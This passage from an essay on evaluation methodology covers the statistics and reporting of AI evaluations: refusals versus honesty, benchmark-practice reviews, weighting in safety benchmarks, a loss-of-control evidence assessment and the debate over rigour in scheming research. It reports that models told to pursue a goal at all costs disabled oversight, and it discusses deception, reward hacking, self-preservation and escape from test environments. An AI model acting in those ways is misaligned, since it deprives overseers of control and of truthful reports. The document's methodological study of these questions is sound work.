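The counts per unit are the most useful entry, because readers can recalculate most of the others from them. Readers can also use them to answer questions that the team didn't ask. All 60 lies that disappeared were in scenarios A to D, so refusals can account for all of them only if at least 60 of the 80 refusals were in those scenarios too. If the team finds only 20 refusals there, answers that the judge marked as honest must have replaced at least 40 of the lies. The team can check this by counting refusals by scenario, without running a new experiment.

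Published reports often lack usable reference points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities, notes that some companies claim scores above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. Others give no human comparison. Some report results only for models with safeguards in place, which understates how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed them.

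NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, has a sensible procedure for the selection rule. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record each change they make along the way to their prompts or scoring rules, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### From 75% to four scenarios

With this information, the team can work out how much of its claim survives.

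1. It trained one model, so it can't make a claim about the method, only about a model trained with it.
2. It hasn't ruled out that the model declines where it would have lied, so "more honest" becomes "lied less often".
3. The gap of 8 points has a standard error of 3.8, which is too large for a share. The team should report the fall from 12% to 6% instead.
4. The interval for that fall includes zero if the 40 scenarios stand for a larger pool, so the claim covers only these 40.
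5. In 36 of them, the judge flagged no more lies than it would for a perfectly honest model. Everything the team learned comes from the other four.

The remaining claim could read, "In the four scenarios where the original model lied in 24 of 25 answers, one model trained with our method lied in 17 of 25 answers in two scenarios and in 1 of 25 in the other two."

That is much less than the original claim, but a fall from 24 lies to 1 is still far too large to be variation between answers. Given this pattern, the team should next write more tempting scenarios, find out how A and B differ from C and D, and ask the declined questions again.

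### Four options when a check fails

A team can repair the metric, replace it, narrow the claim or report no conclusion.

A team should repair the metric when it can measure the fault and the metric would be sound without it. For example, the team can correct a lying rate for judge error, or add scenarios when the interval is too wide. It should then rerun the controls and publish the old figure beside the new one.

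If the claim and a rival explanation predict the same value, more data can't distinguish them, and the team has to replace the metric. For example, it might measure lies per assertion instead of lies per answer. But a team that tries several metrics on the same results may keep the one it likes, which inflates the result just as choosing the best seed does. The team should settle on the new metric before collecting fresh answers. If it can't collect more, it should report every metric it tried.

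Narrowing the claim makes sense when the data are sound but cover less than the team wanted. It takes no extra work, but a title or press summary can easily restate the broad claim. So the limits should go in the sentence that states the result, not in a later section on limitations.

Sometimes the claim is true under some of the remaining explanations and false under others, and no narrower claim would be useful. The team should then report no conclusion, which is different from reporting no effect. METR did this in effect when it declined to rely on any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are still worth publishing, with a note on which experiment would settle the question. If teams publish only their clear successes, later reviewers will overestimate how often such effects occur.

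### How practice stands

Few benchmarks come with all of this information. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these, 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. About 53% offered some evidence of validity and 32% included a human baseline, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving out uncertainty estimates is the hardest omission to excuse, because calculating an interval takes far less work than gathering evidence of validity.

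These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon;
- measure it and nothing else, for instance by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format;
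- choose items that represent the whole task;
- state the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for test questions to leak into training data;
- compare models with statistical methods;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

The eight recommendations come with a checklist. Benchmarks aren't expected to satisfy every item, but researchers are asked to publish the completed checklist and explain whatever they skipped. This is a good rule, since it makes omissions visible without forbidding them. But none of the recommendations is to state what score to expect if a rival explanation were true, so a benchmark could follow all eight and still be unable to tell refusals from honesty.

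#### Safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those had a principled justification for how they did so. Although 94% included some acknowledgement of uncertainty, it was typically a disclaimer, which doesn't tell readers how far off the score might be. About a third included a statement of which risks they left out.

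One of their ten recommendations is to weight failures by how often people make the request in real life:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence of such requests}$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also almost three times as common, so by this formula the model complies with about six times as many hateful requests as self-harm requests, even though the two refusal rates look similar. The calculation assumes that ordinary requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, which is doubtful when those prompts are designed to trick the model.

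Weighting can also change what a number measures. Yu and colleagues built an illustrative benchmark of conversations with teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The difference comes mainly from the assumed platform shares, 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The ratio is a reasonable guide to where better responses would help the most teenagers, as the researchers intend, but it would be a badly misleading comparison of how safe the models are.

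#### The loss-of-control assessment

Uuk and colleagues examined individual experiments instead of benchmarks. They reviewed 19 studies that bear on eight properties they linked to a loss of control. Some studies bear on more than one property, which gives 25 study-property pairs. Three raters marked each pair "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" for construct validity (whether the study measures the property), content validity (whether it covers all of the property) and external validity (whether the results carry over to real deployment).

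A single rating of "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". If there was none, two or more ratings of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the result, and fewer than two made it "weakly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the evidence and are not probabilities.

Six properties were weakly plausible, including strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. Autonomous replication was speculative because its two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was weakly implausible. These verdicts depend heavily on how strict the raters are. Stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, and more lenient ones would have reversed the verdict on situational awareness.

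The rubric itself has a problem, because its marks cluster in the middle of the scale. Of the 75 final marks, 63 were "proceed with caution", including 24 of the 25 for external validity, so the rubric hardly distinguishes one study from another. Agreement between the raters was 0.24 on a common measure that allows for chance and 0.67 on one designed for lopsided data. Uuk and colleagues rightly point out that the clustering lowers the first figure. But raters who nearly always give the same mark will agree whatever they are reading, so the second figure is not very reassuring either.

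The rubric also has no item for sample size, intervals or judge error. A study could score well on it even if its headline metric is based on very few answers.

Official guidance is recent and incomplete. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The guidance from NAAIMES covers choosing a construct, checking for saturation and testing automatic judges against human ones. It excludes tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), such as the invented team's lying rate, and it also excludes the interpretation of results.

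### The dispute over strictness

Some researchers want safety experiments to meet standards like those for clinical trials, because safety results can decide whether a company releases a model. Medical researchers often publish a trial's plan before they have results, and the CONSORT checklist sets out the minimum that their final report must contain.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, support this view with an example from the 1970s, when several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people thought she had coined a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked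 for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same faults in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. They find too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and no clear null hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, and the models disabled oversight to do so. Without a control condition that omits this instruction, it is hard to tell whether the models were scheming or just following it.

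The other side replies that a claim of existence needs only one well-documented case. If a model has broken out of a test environment once, we can conclude that it is able to without a confidence interval. The other side also argues that early work has to be fast. The studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed cover systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind when the assessment appeared. Summerfield and colleagues themselves accept that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful.

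The last reply is that waiting can be harmful. Uuk and colleagues argue that where harm may be irreversible, precautions should not wait for scientific consensus. Strong evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available, because no responsible team would let a model copy itself across the real internet to test whether it can.

The first reply is correct but covers less than it seems to, because we have to rule out other explanations even for a single case. "Water bird" was one well-documented case, but a chimpanzee that signed "water" and then "bird" because it saw both would have looked exactly the same.

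The argument about waiting is stronger, but it applies to actions rather than claims. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%, and evidence can justify believing this long before it justifies claiming that a model schemes. A company can therefore delay a release because of a weak result and still describe the result as weak. Uuk and colleagues recognise that this reasoning has limits, since a society that guarded against every imaginable disaster would run out of resources. False alarms can also damage a field's credibility, as the ape researchers found.

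Much of the dispute disappears once we separate how fully a team reports its work from how strong its evidence is. CONSORT allows small trials but requires researchers to describe them fully. Likewise, a safety team in a hurry can test four scenarios instead of 200 and skip a control, if it says so and claims no more than the results support. Full reporting adds little delay because the team has already counted most of the items on the list.

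### What each kind of claim needs

How strict to be also depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: "the model has deceived a user" | A transcript that people have checked, a control without the suspected prompt, and the number of attempts | An interval, reference points, differences between units |
| Rate: "it lies in 6% of answers" | Units drawn from the population in the claim, an interval based on those units, judge error | An upper reference point, differences between units |
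| Comparison: "this model lies less than that one" | The same units for both models, equal judge error, an interval for the difference, tests of rival causes, the selection rule | Exact rates for either model |
| Trend: "newer models lie less" | Everything a comparison needs, the same test and judge throughout, no saturation at either end, a measure without a cut-off, models as units | A fixed target |
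| Threshold: "the model is below the danger level" | A reachable threshold set in advance, an interval entirely on one side of it, a positive control | A ranking of models |

People need to check the transcripts behind an existence claim because a judge raises false alarms even when a model never lies. An existence claim can be about what a model is able to do or about what it tends to do unprompted, and a model deceiving people when told to is evidence only for the first kind.

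A claim that a model can't do something belongs in the last row, because even repeated failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts, whereas one success proves an ability. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try to draw out a model's abilities before measuring them, and warns that tuning the prompts too closely to the test can also distort the result. A developer that reports a score below a danger threshold should describe how hard its testers tried, and show that the same procedure detects the ability in a model known to have it.
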